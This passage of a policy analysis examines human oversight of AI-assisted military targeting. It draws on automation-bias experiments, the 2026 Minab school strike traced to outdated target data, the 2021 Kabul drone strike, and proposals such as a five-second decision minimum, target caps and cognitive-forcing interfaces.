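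Extra time helps people much less when they have nothing more to look at. In the face-matching experiment, the time limit applied to viewing the photographs, which disappeared before the system's verdict was shown. Participants then had only their memory to compare it with. When the system was wrong, participants who had been guessing switched to its answer 33 percent of the time, compared with 6.7 percent for those who had felt definite. Time probably helped participants by letting them form a firm view of their own before they saw the verdict.

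People can take longer over a decision and still make a worse one. In the study of performance pressure, people who stood to lose money spent 40 percent longer on their first answer and 10 percent longer on the AI's advice than people under no such pressure, yet used the advice less well. *Raising the Stakes (2025)* likewise found that participants with more at stake took longer and deferred more to wrong advice, although the difference in deference was only a trend. Neither study assigned extra time at random, so participants may have taken longer because they were anxious or unsure, and deferred for the same reason. Still, the results suggest that a serious decision does not automatically make people check the machine's advice properly.

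How people use a pause may matter more than how long it lasts. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people made better decisions when they were made to consider the advice closely at times when their trust was high. A ten-second "AI is thinking" message did not correct excessive distrust.

Officers reportedly spent 20 seconds reviewing each of Lavender's targets, confirming that the target was a man. With 20 minutes but still no access to the raw intelligence, they could have done little more than repeat that check. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think that the accounts of such short reviews were probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. If so, a stricter cut-off score would have protected more people than longer reviews.

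Minutes per file also don't measure how tired, stressed or overloaded the reviewer is. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that a person has a limited supply of judgement in any period, and that fatigue, stress and overload use it up. They write that "a nap is sometimes the operationally sound decision". Their argument is philosophical and isn't based on measurements, but it's a good reason to doubt that a reviewer's fortieth file gets the same scrutiny as the first. They also conclude that an overloaded commander may do better to hand some tasks to software and save her judgement for the rest.

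### From volunteers to targeting staff

Experiments on students and volunteers are reasonable evidence that these tendencies exist, but poor evidence of how often a targeting staff would approve a wrong strike. It isn't clear whether they overstate or understate the problem.

Experience offers only partial protection against wrong advice. Among the pathologists, those with more experience relied less on the AI. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced and very experienced readers were both right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, the inexperienced readers were right 19.8 percent of the time and the very experienced ones 45.5 percent.

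Target analysts may also learn less from experience than doctors do. A radiologist can often find out from a biopsy whether a reading was correct. The Israeli military rarely counted the civilians its strikes killed in Gaza, so years of practice could have left an officer just as confident but no more accurate.

The order of events also differs. At West Point, and in the face and pathology experiments, people judged for themselves before they saw any advice, but an analyst using Maven may find the yellow box already drawn around the lorry. Wrong advice did much more damage in the drone experiment, where it could appear at the same time as the object, than at West Point. The tasks are too different for a proper comparison, but laboratory figures from people who answered before seeing advice may well understate the danger of wrong advice.

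Machines in laboratory experiments also make many more mistakes than a good operational system should. The West Point advice was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Suppose a system makes ten mistakes in 100 files and reviewers miss 20 percent of them, so two get through. With a better system that makes only two mistakes, reviewers might grow complacent and miss 60 percent, letting 1.2 through on average. The better system is still safer, but the reviewers contribute much less to that safety than their commander probably assumes.

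The largest gap in this research is the range of times tested. These experiments compare a few seconds with a few seconds more, which is relevant to a Patriot crew. None compares the 36 minutes a stretched staff might have for a target file with the two hours a full check might take. An armed force could test this in peacetime by planting known errors in old files and giving its analysts different amounts of time and different access to the raw intelligence.

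## The strike on the Minab school

The old US target files for Iran contained at least one error of this kind. They listed a building in Minab, a town near the Strait of Hormuz, as a military site, although it had been a primary school for about ten years. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

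US military investigators attribute the strike to American forces, but by late September the Pentagon had not published their report. Most of the public account therefore comes from unnamed officials who described parts of the inquiry to reporters. These officials largely agree that the target data was out of date, but they emphasize different reasons why nobody noticed.

### A school on an old target list

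The school building once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. According to the satellite analysis in The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, it was walled off from the base in 2015, had its own entrances by early 2016, and had a visible outdoor play area by 2017. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an openly partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, adds that a 2018 image shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a local business listing and a public website with dozens of photographs of its pupils, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

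The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, runs the main US target database. Each entry has a number and an agency that is supposed to keep it current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the agency responsible for the Minab entry was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff at Central Command. It is a bad sign that someone who knows the process was unsure which.

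In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the target database, a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual entry and whose replacement is years late. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated its entry. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* cites an unnamed US official who gave a similar account and added that the people who develop targets did not know the building was a school.

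Nobody has explained publicly how those reviewers missed a playground. *Oops we did it again*, a commentary that compares Minab with a strike at Lamerd, offers a guess about Lamerd that would also fit Minab. An analyst may have worked from one large rectangle drawn around the whole compound, seen that the base was still there, and marked the entry "no change".

### The last weeks of planning

American planners had been listing targets in Iran for decades, and they added hundreds more in the weeks before the war. The Post could not establish whether the school was among those additions, but a former senior defence official said it would be surprising if it wasn't already on a list. One of the Post's sources said planners had recorded the building as a factory. Another knew only of an arms depot in the same area.

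Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN) that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

Yuan (2026), writing for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, relays more of CNN's reporting in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*. Both the old database and its replacement carried notices that staff had to update information on Iranian targets before using it. Under pressure from Pentagon leaders, analysts started with the targets most dangerous to US forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft, which also move. They did not get to many lower-priority sites, and some of the entries for those sites were ten years old.

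That order of work was sensible, but striking the remaining sites anyway was a mistake. It is unclear whether the officer who approved the Minab target saw a warning on that entry or knew only that the files in general were old.

At least two other reviews might have caught the error. Commanders can ask intelligence agencies to vet a target, and a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip this on the first day of a campaign. No public account establishes whether Central Command asked. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, a Semafor report (Albergotti, 2026), staff also normally look over planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can send the target for an automated comparison of old and new images. Military experts told Albergotti they did not know whether anyone had requested one.

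No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site, according to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg's findings. Central Command's civilian-harm team was reportedly cut from ten people to one. TribLIVE reports that Captain Tim Hawkins, the command's spokesman, denied that only one person had the job but would not give details.

### The morning of the strike

US officials said the air campaign began at 9.45 a.m. local time, according to Amnesty International (2026). It was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. When teachers heard that bombs were falling on Tehran, they began phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. At 10.15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing.

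Satellite imagery from about 10.30 shows the compound undamaged. The provincial governor said the strike came at 10.45. Abdollah Karyanipak, who lost two sons, told the Post he reached the school at about 11.20 and was waiting outside when the first missile hit. He gave the interview in the presence of a local media organisation with government ties, so his account needs some caution, but the governor's does too. By either account, the war had begun at least an hour before the strike, and children were still waiting for their parents.

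Eight munitions experts who studied a video for the Post identified the missile hitting a building near the school as a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the US Navy fires. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. The number of missiles is less certain. Erfan writes that two hit the school and its grounds, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* counts three against the compound as a whole. The Associated Press found damage to at least five buildings and could not tell how many missiles had struck the school itself.

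Counts of the dead also vary:

| Source | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Airwars, from open sources | 157 people identified, including 123 children; total between 157 and 168 |
| NPR, March | At least 165 civilians |
| Iranian state media, as the Post reported in March | At least 175 people |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reported | 168 children and 14 adults |

Airwars has the most useful count because it identified the victims. All 123 children were 13 or younger. The adults included 26 school staff and five parents who each also lost at least one child. Airwars's upper limit of 168 deaths matches a total that Iranian media published soon after the strike, which suggests that later reports may have mistaken the total number of people killed for the number of children killed. Foreign reporters have had little access to the site, and Iran shut down the internet on the day of the attack.

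### The inquiry

Within a week, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible, according to CNN's sources. On 11 March, The New York Times reported preliminary findings from the military's investigation that Central Command officers had created the coordinates from outdated DIA data (*U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, reprinted in the Oman Observer, 2026). The same day, NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation.

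Officials conceded much less in public. President Trump suggested that Iran had attacked the school. Lowell reports in *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that this claim came from an early US intelligence assessment, which officials dismissed almost at once. Four months after the attack, Trump told reporters, "I don't think it was us." In mid-July he said that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but doubted there could be a conclusive report. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said the findings would come out "when the appropriate time is right".

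An officer from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, and the command kept it for further examination. By early July the Pentagon had not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. CNN's sources called that unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A US official replied that the formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the delay was due to failures going back years and involving several layers of the system.

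The official's explanation is plausible, since an agency whose own data was at fault should not judge the case. But it doesn't explain why Central Command, according to the same sources, let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews. US forces were still choosing targets in Iran and could have used those lessons at once. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and describe what had gone wrong.

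Two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account in July. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, also said Congress had not received enough information. Bloomberg published its investigation in September, citing officials involved in the unreleased review. They said the report had been nearly complete for months. A Pentagon spokesperson said only that the incident was still under investigation.

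### Who or what was to blame

Stale data explains why the school was on the list. Almost every account mentions the stale data, and the 2019 note is strong evidence that the correct information existed inside the US government. On 3 March, before any of this was public, Al Jazeera (2026) concluded that the targeting was likely deliberate. Later reporting makes it much more likely that the strike on the school was a mistake, but it relies largely on American officials, and outsiders cannot check the file.

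Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people rather than AI. They say that analysts missed changes in the images or failed to enter what they knew, and that an internet search could have prevented the strike. They also say that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the base was a fixed site that staff had chosen in advance. This is a good argument against the idea that an algorithm mistook a school for a base, and none of the accounts establishes that one did. The Post reported that Maven suggested and ranked targets for the campaign, but did not report that it picked this one.

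Bloomberg's September findings, as Erfan summarises them, concern a different kind of reliance. Maven helped staff build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours, and some Central Command personnel reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, which it didn't do. *Bloomberg* (2026), a summary of the same investigation in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, also lists excessive trust in AI among the causes. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI for the strike goes too far, because the review is unpublished and the article itself describes three failures that compounded one another.

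Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Its denial of responsibility for the data seems fair, because Palantir did not write the entry for Minab. But if some staff thought the software was checking the intelligence and Palantir thought that was the military's job, possibly nobody was checking it. After the strike, the company reportedly added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags errors that human reviewers missed. The addition suggests that this check had been missing, though it doesn't prove that Palantir was at fault.

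The evidence that staff cuts contributed to the strike is weaker. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of the administration's cuts to civilian-harm staff and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. The cuts removed people who might have asked about the building, but no public evidence shows that the larger team would have opened the file on it.

Haste is better supported, because CNN's sources describe a particular decision to go ahead despite warnings. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that the software largely did what its makers had programmed it to do, while the people using it may have been unable to keep up. But haste does not easily explain why the error went uncorrected for the preceding decade. The wall went up in 2015, and for most of the years that followed nobody needed a thousand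 targets in a day. Staff had time to correct the entry and looked at the building more than once. Haste probably removed the military's last chance to find a mistake that it had already missed when it had more time.

### Which checks could have exposed the error

The table applies several possible checks to the reported facts. The answers are inferences, since the target file is secret.

| Check | Would it have exposed the error? | What it would have required |
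|---|---|---|
| A few more seconds at approval | Almost certainly not | Evidence of a school on the approver's screen |
| Comparing recent and old images | Very probably | A reviewer who asked what each building was now used for |
| Searching the second database | Yes, if the search found the 2019 note | Access to the tool and a search by location |
| Searching the internet | Probably | Someone to match the school's listing to the coordinates |
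| A civilian-harm reviewer | Possibly | Time, and sources beyond the target file and the no-strike list |
| Fewer targets that day | Not by itself | Staff using the time saved to update this entry |
| A ban on striking entries marked as out of date | No, but it would have stopped the strike until someone updated the entry | Commanders unable to waive it for convenience |

In the Patriot case, a few more seconds would probably have helped because the aircraft's path was changing, but a building like the Minab school looks the same ten seconds later. A ten-second delay is long enough to read a warning about old data, but the commanders in CNN's account apparently knew of the warnings and went ahead.

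A fresh image would have been far more useful, and the military would not have had to wait for one. CNN reported that an image from December 2025 showed people apparently playing in the school's yard. Even on a holiday, the pitch and playground markings would have been visible. The reviewer would still have needed an older image for comparison. According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers with outdated information would otherwise have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. The earlier reviews are also a reason for caution, because looking at a site again doesn't help much if the reviewer only confirms that the base is still there.

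If the comparison took five minutes per target, a thousand targets would take about 83 hours of work, or seven people on 12-hour shifts. At half an hour per target, the work would take 42 people. These times are assumptions, but they suggest that staff could have done the check even on the busiest day. They could also have done most of it beforehand.

Searching the second database could have given the answer directly, because an analyst had already recorded it there. But that search would work only for sites that someone had noticed and logged. An internet search could catch others, though online listings can be wrong or out of date, so a match should lead to a closer look before anyone removes the target. Palantir's new function could perhaps run both searches for every target. Whether it would have caught the error at Minab depends on whether it has access to the analyst's tool, recent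 imagery or the open internet. If it can read only the main target database, it might find nothing wrong except the entry's age.

Critics of the staff cuts sometimes understate how hard a civilian-harm reviewer's job would have been. One person reviewing a thousand targets in a 12-hour shift has 43 seconds for each, and ten people dividing the list have a little over seven minutes. Reviewers might therefore start with the targets that have the highest predicted civilian casualties, and a school listed as a naval building could look safe. Sorting the files by oldest intelligence first would have moved Minab much closer to the top.

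Checking the no-strike list might not have helped either. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre from 2024, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date. The cuts then stopped the centre's work on updating it. With more staff, the centre might eventually have added the school, but it would first have had to learn that the school existed.

A shorter target list would have prevented the strike if commanders had limited it to entries that staff had updated. If they had halved the list but kept the same stale data, the school might still have been on it, or might have come up later in the week. Leaving out the whole base would also have had a military disadvantage, since it was a naval site about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz. With a corrected entry, commanders could, for example, have spared the school building and attacked the rest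 of the base at night, when there were no lessons.

The legal argument that these checks were feasible is strong. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. The building could not move, the United States had planned for this war for decades, and the United States and Israel chose when to begin. Checking an existing satellite image beforehand would not have revealed the attack, even if commanders needed surprise on the opening day.

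A delay might have saved most of the children even if nobody had checked the target again. Iran closed its schools half an hour before the time the governor gave for the strike, so a day later the same missiles would probably have hit a nearly empty building. The target entry would still have been wrong, and anyone sheltering there could have died.

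## Waiting periods and limits on the number of targets

A day's delay at Minab would have saved lives, but mostly by luck. Armed forces also practise tactical patience, which means deliberately holding fire to observe longer, understand more and find other options.

### What a force can do with extra time

Stewart and Hinds, a military adviser and a legal adviser at the ICRC, argue that a faster tempo often increases the risk to civilians and that patience reduces it. With more time, a drone crew can learn when families come and go. Planners can work out how the enemy, their own troops and local people are likely to react. The commander can move another unit into place, send a warning, or find a way to avoid using force. Civilians can also use the time to take shelter, get food and water, or leave.

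Much of this is standard military advice, and Stewart and Hinds quote similar advice from planning doctrine and a NATO handbook. However, they give no casualty figures comparing patient forces with hasty ones, and their main example is a strike that went wrong.

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a US drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. An attack at the airport had killed 13 Americans three days earlier, and US forces expected another. General Kenneth McKenzie, who led Central Command, said afterwards that the forces had lacked "the luxury of time" to establish a pattern of life, according to Government Executive's *‘Horrible Mistake’* (2021).

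Yet observers had watched the targeted car for about eight hours before the strike, according to the Department of War's account of the same briefing. Roll Call (2021) reported that McKenzie also denied it was a "rushed strike". His statements are compatible, because in eight hours a crew can follow a car around a city but can't learn what the driver does on an ordinary day or who is usually at the house.

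The crew also misread what it did see. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people and found that the strike cell in Qatar had made a series of assumptions over those eight hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* criticises analysts for treating ordinary acts as confirmation of a threat. These acts included driving a very common type of car, handing over a bag and filling water bottles in a place with water shortages. Said saw no reason to question the original intelligence. According to the defence publisher Janes, he thought the mistake was probably in linking it to that house and that car.

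The Kabul strike is therefore weaker support for waiting than it first appears. Another day of watching might have revealed the driver's routine and the children at the house, but the same people, still suspicious, might also have misread more of his ordinary acts.

The crew also believed that waiting was dangerous. The car had stopped about three kilometres from the airport, and McKenzie said it could have reached the boundary in moments. They fired while it was parked, partly to reduce the risk to civilians. The short distance would have been a good reason to hurry if the car had held a bomb, but it held none, so there was no real deadline.

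### Whether faster analysis leaves more time to think

In response to the argument for patience, supporters of decision-support software say that if the software does the slow early work, people should have more time before they have to decide whether to fire.

Stewart and Hinds reply that this oversimplifies targeting. Extra time is useful throughout the process because people come to understand a situation by working on it. They quote Dwight Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. An officer who receives a finished plan may not know which facts ruled out the alternatives and so may not notice when those facts change.

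They also point out that nobody can speed up a pattern of life, and that old footage is a poor substitute for watching it unfold. Video of Kabul from before the Taliban took over would not have shown how people moved around during the evacuation.

They are right about patterns of life, but this is also the best reason to save time elsewhere. Suppose an enemy headquarters will move in 24 hours. If software cuts the analysis from 16 hours to one, the planners have 23 hours left to watch the building instead of eight. They might then need four hours to learn what they would have picked up by doing the analysis themselves, but that still leaves 19 hours for watching. These figures are invented, and the real saving would depend on how much understanding the planners lost.

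That loss depends on which work the software takes over. Analysts learn a great deal by working out whether a brigade could manage without a particular depot, but little by copying coordinates between unconnected systems. A force could automate the copying and have analysts continue to assess how much the depot matters.

When a staff finishes a target file 15 hours early, the commander decides whether it uses those hours to keep watching the building or to start another file. The public figures from the Iran campaign are mostly counts of targets, and they don't indicate that anyone watched each target for longer.

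### A five-second minimum

Congress could legislate a minimum time for human decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. In June 2026, Carson, Steinhauser and Beall (2026), who lead that advocacy group and two others, urged Congress to use the annual defence bill to keep humans in control of lethal decisions.

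Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by its analyst Jacqueline Viteznik, describes how a five-second minimum wait would work. The five seconds would run from the machine's recommendation to the engagement. The rule would cover attacks on people and on platforms such as ships and vehicles, but not systems that intercept incoming munitions, such as Trophy, which defeats anti-tank rockets within milliseconds. Commanders could waive the minimum for operational reasons if they notified Congress, and the armed services could require longer waits where many civilians were present or the target was ambiguous.

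The proposal would also make human approval the default, so a force that wanted a weapon to fire without it would have to justify this through a waiver or an exclusion. That change may matter more than the five-second wait.

Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that time is not enough without training, a screen that shows the basis for the recommendation, and commanders who expect staff to question it. One of its examples supports this. After the Tornado shootdown in 2003, the US Army kept Patriot launchers on standby so that someone would have to take an extra step before firing. A tactical director later ordered the launchers to ready status, meaning only to prepare, but the order triggered an automatic engagement and the missile hit a second friendly aircraft. The director either did not know this would happen or had forgotten, and so did not realise that the added step was the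 last chance to refuse.

### The studies behind the figure

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that people need about three seconds to gain even minimal awareness of a situation, and that their understanding improves until about seven. Viteznik adds that waiting more than ten seconds can have real drawbacks. A five-second wait falls between the three-second minimum and the ten-second limit.

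The lower figures come from research on drivers taking over from automated cars. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed 34 people animated videos of motorway traffic lasting from one to 20 seconds. After each video, participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and said which were going faster or slower than their own. Their counts of the cars stopped improving once the videos reached about seven seconds, and their placement of them at about 12, but their judgement of speed was still improving at 20. An operator who must decide whether a boat is attacking needs to judge its movement, so may continue to benefit from more time well beyond seven seconds.

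The three-second figure appears in a pilot study in which seven people pressed a key when they felt ready to take over. The shortest time was three seconds, but participants generally considered 12 seconds sufficient. In the main experiment, people's memory of which lane each car was in also stopped improving after three seconds, but remembering the lanes falls far short of understanding what the cars were doing.

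Lu and colleagues reject any general recommendation for handover times because the time needed depends strongly on how complex the traffic is. They warn that they may have underestimated the time needed, since their volunteers were young people at an engineering university who had no distractions. The volunteers' sense of having had enough time was also a poor guide, because it did not correlate significantly with their performance.

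Lu and colleagues cite another driving study that supports the proposal better. Few drivers in that experiment dealt safely with a hazard on two seconds' notice, while drivers with five or eight seconds did considerably better. But they also cite *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, in which Samuel and colleagues (2016) found that drivers needed at least eight seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as when they had been driving all along. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) estimate that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds. Two seconds therefore seems too short for most people, but these results don't establish that five is enough.

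Much less evidence supports the ten-second limit. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011), 24 volunteers played a soldier guarding a checkpoint in a computer simulation. A handheld map showed the positions of friendly soldiers. When the map was ten seconds out of date, the players shot more friendly figures, even after the researchers warned them about the lag. The share of enemies they shot did not change significantly.

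The players in this experiment saw old information, but they did not have to wait before firing. The only lag Bryant and Smith tested was ten seconds, a choice they call "somewhat arbitrary", so their experiment does not show how long a pause can safely last. It does suggest that the display must stay live during a pause, because otherwise the operator will act on outdated information.

The Tornado case doesn't fit the proposal well either. Americans for Responsible Innovation writes that the operator had less than ten seconds, but Britain's Ministry of Defence, which investigated the accident, reported that the crew had about a minute. If the ministry is right, a five-second minimum would have changed nothing. The rule might not have applied anyway, because the Patriot had classified the plane as an incoming missile, and incoming munitions are the clearest exclusion from the rule. Excluding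 certain targets works only if the machine identifies them correctly.

### Where five seconds would matter

The proposed five-second minimum adds up to 83 minutes for 1,000 targets. Divided among 20 reviewers, that is about four minutes per reviewer in a 12-hour shift. Even the 20-second reviews that officers described for Lavender were four times as long as the minimum. The rule would have little effect on planned strikes, including one like Minab, where the approver would have needed different information.

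A waiting period would matter mainly in rapid engagements, when a system could otherwise fire as soon as it recognised a target. Viteznik imagines a naval intelligence officer whose console recommends an attack on a fast boat with 94 percent confidence. The officer has time to read the score, but not to ask whether the radio signal behind it came from that boat. At 40 knots, the boat would travel about 100 metres during a five-second pause. If it is still several kilometres away, the pause would do little harm.

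But a five-second minimum for each recommendation does not guarantee that each gets five seconds of attention. If ten boats appear together and all ten countdowns run at once, the officer has an average of half a second for each. To prevent this, the law would have to bar overlapping countdowns for one person or limit how many recommendations that person receives.

Waivers are another weak point. Before the Iran war, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old data for expediency, and a commander in a hurry could waive a five-second wait for the same reason. Having to notify Congress would at least create a record that someone outside the command could question.

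### Caps on the number of targets

Human Rights Watch wants states to stop using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until they meet several conditions. One is that the speed and scale of these systems stay within "the cognitive capacities of users". This condition implies a limit on how many targets a force may ask each person to check, though Human Rights Watch gives no number.

The review-capacity sum can supply such a limit if a force first decides how long a proper check takes:

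*maximum targets per day = reviewers × hours per shift ÷ hours per check*

Twenty reviewers working 12-hour shifts and spending two hours on each target can check at most 120 targets a day, or six per reviewer. If software cuts the time a proper check takes to half an hour, the maximum rises to 480. A better tool can therefore raise the cap, provided the force has shown that the shorter check catches as many errors.

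A fixed daily cap is simple to audit but doesn't adjust for staffing. If half of the reviewers fall ill, each of the 120 targets gets only an hour of review. A cap of six targets per reviewer would automatically cut the list to 60. A commander who wants more targets would also have a reason to train more reviewers, but might be tempted to count people who lack the training.

A flat cap on the number of targets treats them all alike, even though some take longer to check than others. Suppose a day's list has 1,000 targets, 900 of them already vetted by staff, and the whole list would take 350 hours to check. Twenty reviewers have only 240 hours between them, but the commander could postpone 55 of the new targets, which take two hours each, and strike the other 945. A flat cap of 120 targets would rule out most of those strikes without improving the checks on them. A better rule would cap the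 total hours of checking that a day's list may require.

Commanders could evade a cap by treating a whole compound as one target, which would make it easier to miss a school inside. They might also see the cap as a quota to fill, as Schmitt warned about Israel's daily limit on civilians at risk. Commanders would still have to choose which targets to drop, and they would probably keep the most valuable ones, even if those targets had the oldest files.

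For planned strikes, a cap on the number of targets can protect hours of review, much more than a five-second minimum wait can. It is hard to decide where to set the cap. A force could plant errors in the files analysts review, then add files to each shift until the analysts start to miss errors they would otherwise catch.

### When waiting pays

Waiting before a particular strike is worthwhile if

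*fall in the chance of a mistaken strike × harm the mistake would do > chance of losing the target × value of striking it*

A waiting period has no benefit if nobody uses the time to check the target. When the target is a building, waiting carries almost no risk of losing it.

The examples below use invented numbers and measure harm in civilian deaths. The last column gives the value at which waiting and striking immediately are equally good, which is the average number of deaths avoided by waiting divided by the chance of losing the target.

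| Target and wait | Chance of a mistaken strike | Deaths if mistaken | Average deaths avoided | Chance of losing target | Break-even value, in lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters building, one day | Falls from 4% to 1% | 50 | 1.5 | 2% | 75 |
| Visiting general, 30 minutes | Falls from 10% to 5% | 30 | 1.5 | 30% | 5 |
| Missile launcher, ten minutes | Falls from 4% to 3% | 10 | 0.1 | 60% | 0.17 |

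Waiting to strike the headquarters is better unless the strike is worth more than 75 lives. Waiting to strike the launcher is better only if that strike is worth less than about a sixth of a life, so a commander who expects the launcher to fire on a town should not wait.

As in judging proportionality, however, military advantage can rarely be measured in lives saved, and the law provides no formula for weighing it against lives lost. Even when a strike saves lives, many would be those of the attacker's own soldiers, while the victims of a mistaken strike would be civilians on the other side.

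The break-even value helps because a commander doesn't have to convert the advantage into an exact number of lives. Few people would argue that an ordinary headquarters is worth 75 lives. Reasonable commanders could disagree about whether the general is worth five, and more precise arithmetic would not settle that disagreement.

The sum also leaves out any harm the target does during the wait, which should be added to the right side. It applies only to strikes that would already be lawful, so it can't justify attacking someone whom the law presumes to be a civilian, however valuable a target they would be if the suspicion were correct.

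A pause as short as five seconds doesn't have to prevent many mistakes to be justified. Suppose the delay lets one attacking boat in 1,000 get through, stopping a boat saves 20 lives, and a mistaken strike kills ten people. The pause then saves as many lives as it loses if it prevents one mistaken strike in every 500 engagements. This is probably the best argument for the five-second proposal, although none of the studies behind it tested whether a pause of that length would prevent that many mistakes.

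The rule is least reliable when people are confidently wrong, as they were in Kabul. A force loses a target's value by waiting only if the target is genuine, so the right side of the rule should be multiplied by the probability that the target is genuine. Suppose a car may be carrying a bomb that would kill 50 people, and a mistaken strike would kill ten. Watching the car for an hour would expose half of all mistakes, but a real bomber would have a 20 percent chance of getting through.

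A crew that is 90 percent sure of its target expects that watching will save 0.5 lives and lose nine, so it fires. A crew that is 10 percent sure expects that watching will save 4.5 lives and lose one, so it waits. A crew that is confident but wrong may therefore calculate that it has no time to look again, even though it most needs to. The force could partly correct for this by using its record of how often similar identifications have been wrong, if it has kept one, instead of the crew's confidence.

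## Required checks, second reviewers and the power to stop

The analysts who followed the wrong car through Kabul had eight hours to test their suspicion, but they read ordinary acts as confirmation of it. Besides making people wait, an armed force can require them to look for particular evidence, have someone else repeat the work, or let an adviser hold the strike until someone has answered a question. Armed forces already use some of the measures in this table, including higher approval and late cancellation. Others are proposals or come from laboratory experiments.

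| Device | What triggers it | Who acts | What can result | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own view first | A new recommendation | The reviewer, before seeing the software's answer | A disagreement that someone must resolve | The reviewer clings to a bad first guess, or makes the same mistake as the software |
| Evidence against the target | A request for approval | The analyst who proposes the target | A recorded doubt, or more research | Staff paste in a stock phrase |
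| Expiry date | Intelligence passes a set age | The agency that keeps the entry | The strike waits for an update | Staff renew the entry without looking, or a commander waives the rule |
| Second reviewer | Every target, or only the riskier ones | Someone who uses separate sources | Rejection or a query | Both reviewers rely on the same database |
| Higher approval | Expected harm passes a limit | A more senior commander | Approval, changes or refusal | The estimate is too low to trigger it |
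| Adviser's hold | An unresolved legal or civilian-harm concern | A lawyer or civilian-harm specialist | A pause until someone answers or overrules the adviser | The adviser has only seconds, or fears the commander |
| Abort channel | New information after approval | Anyone who receives it | A cancelled or diverted strike | The message arrives too late |

### Interfaces that make people think

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for measures that interrupt a quick decision and make the person reason about it. Doctors have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether such measures would stop people from accepting bad AI advice. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified that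 ingredient 75 percent of the time.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others were given one of three "forcing" designs, in which they had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds. When the AI was wrong, people using the forcing designs chose its ingredient 48 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for people who saw the suggestion at once. They chose the right ingredient 27 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent. Participants with no AI got the same questions right 49 percent of the time, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost when the AI was wrong.

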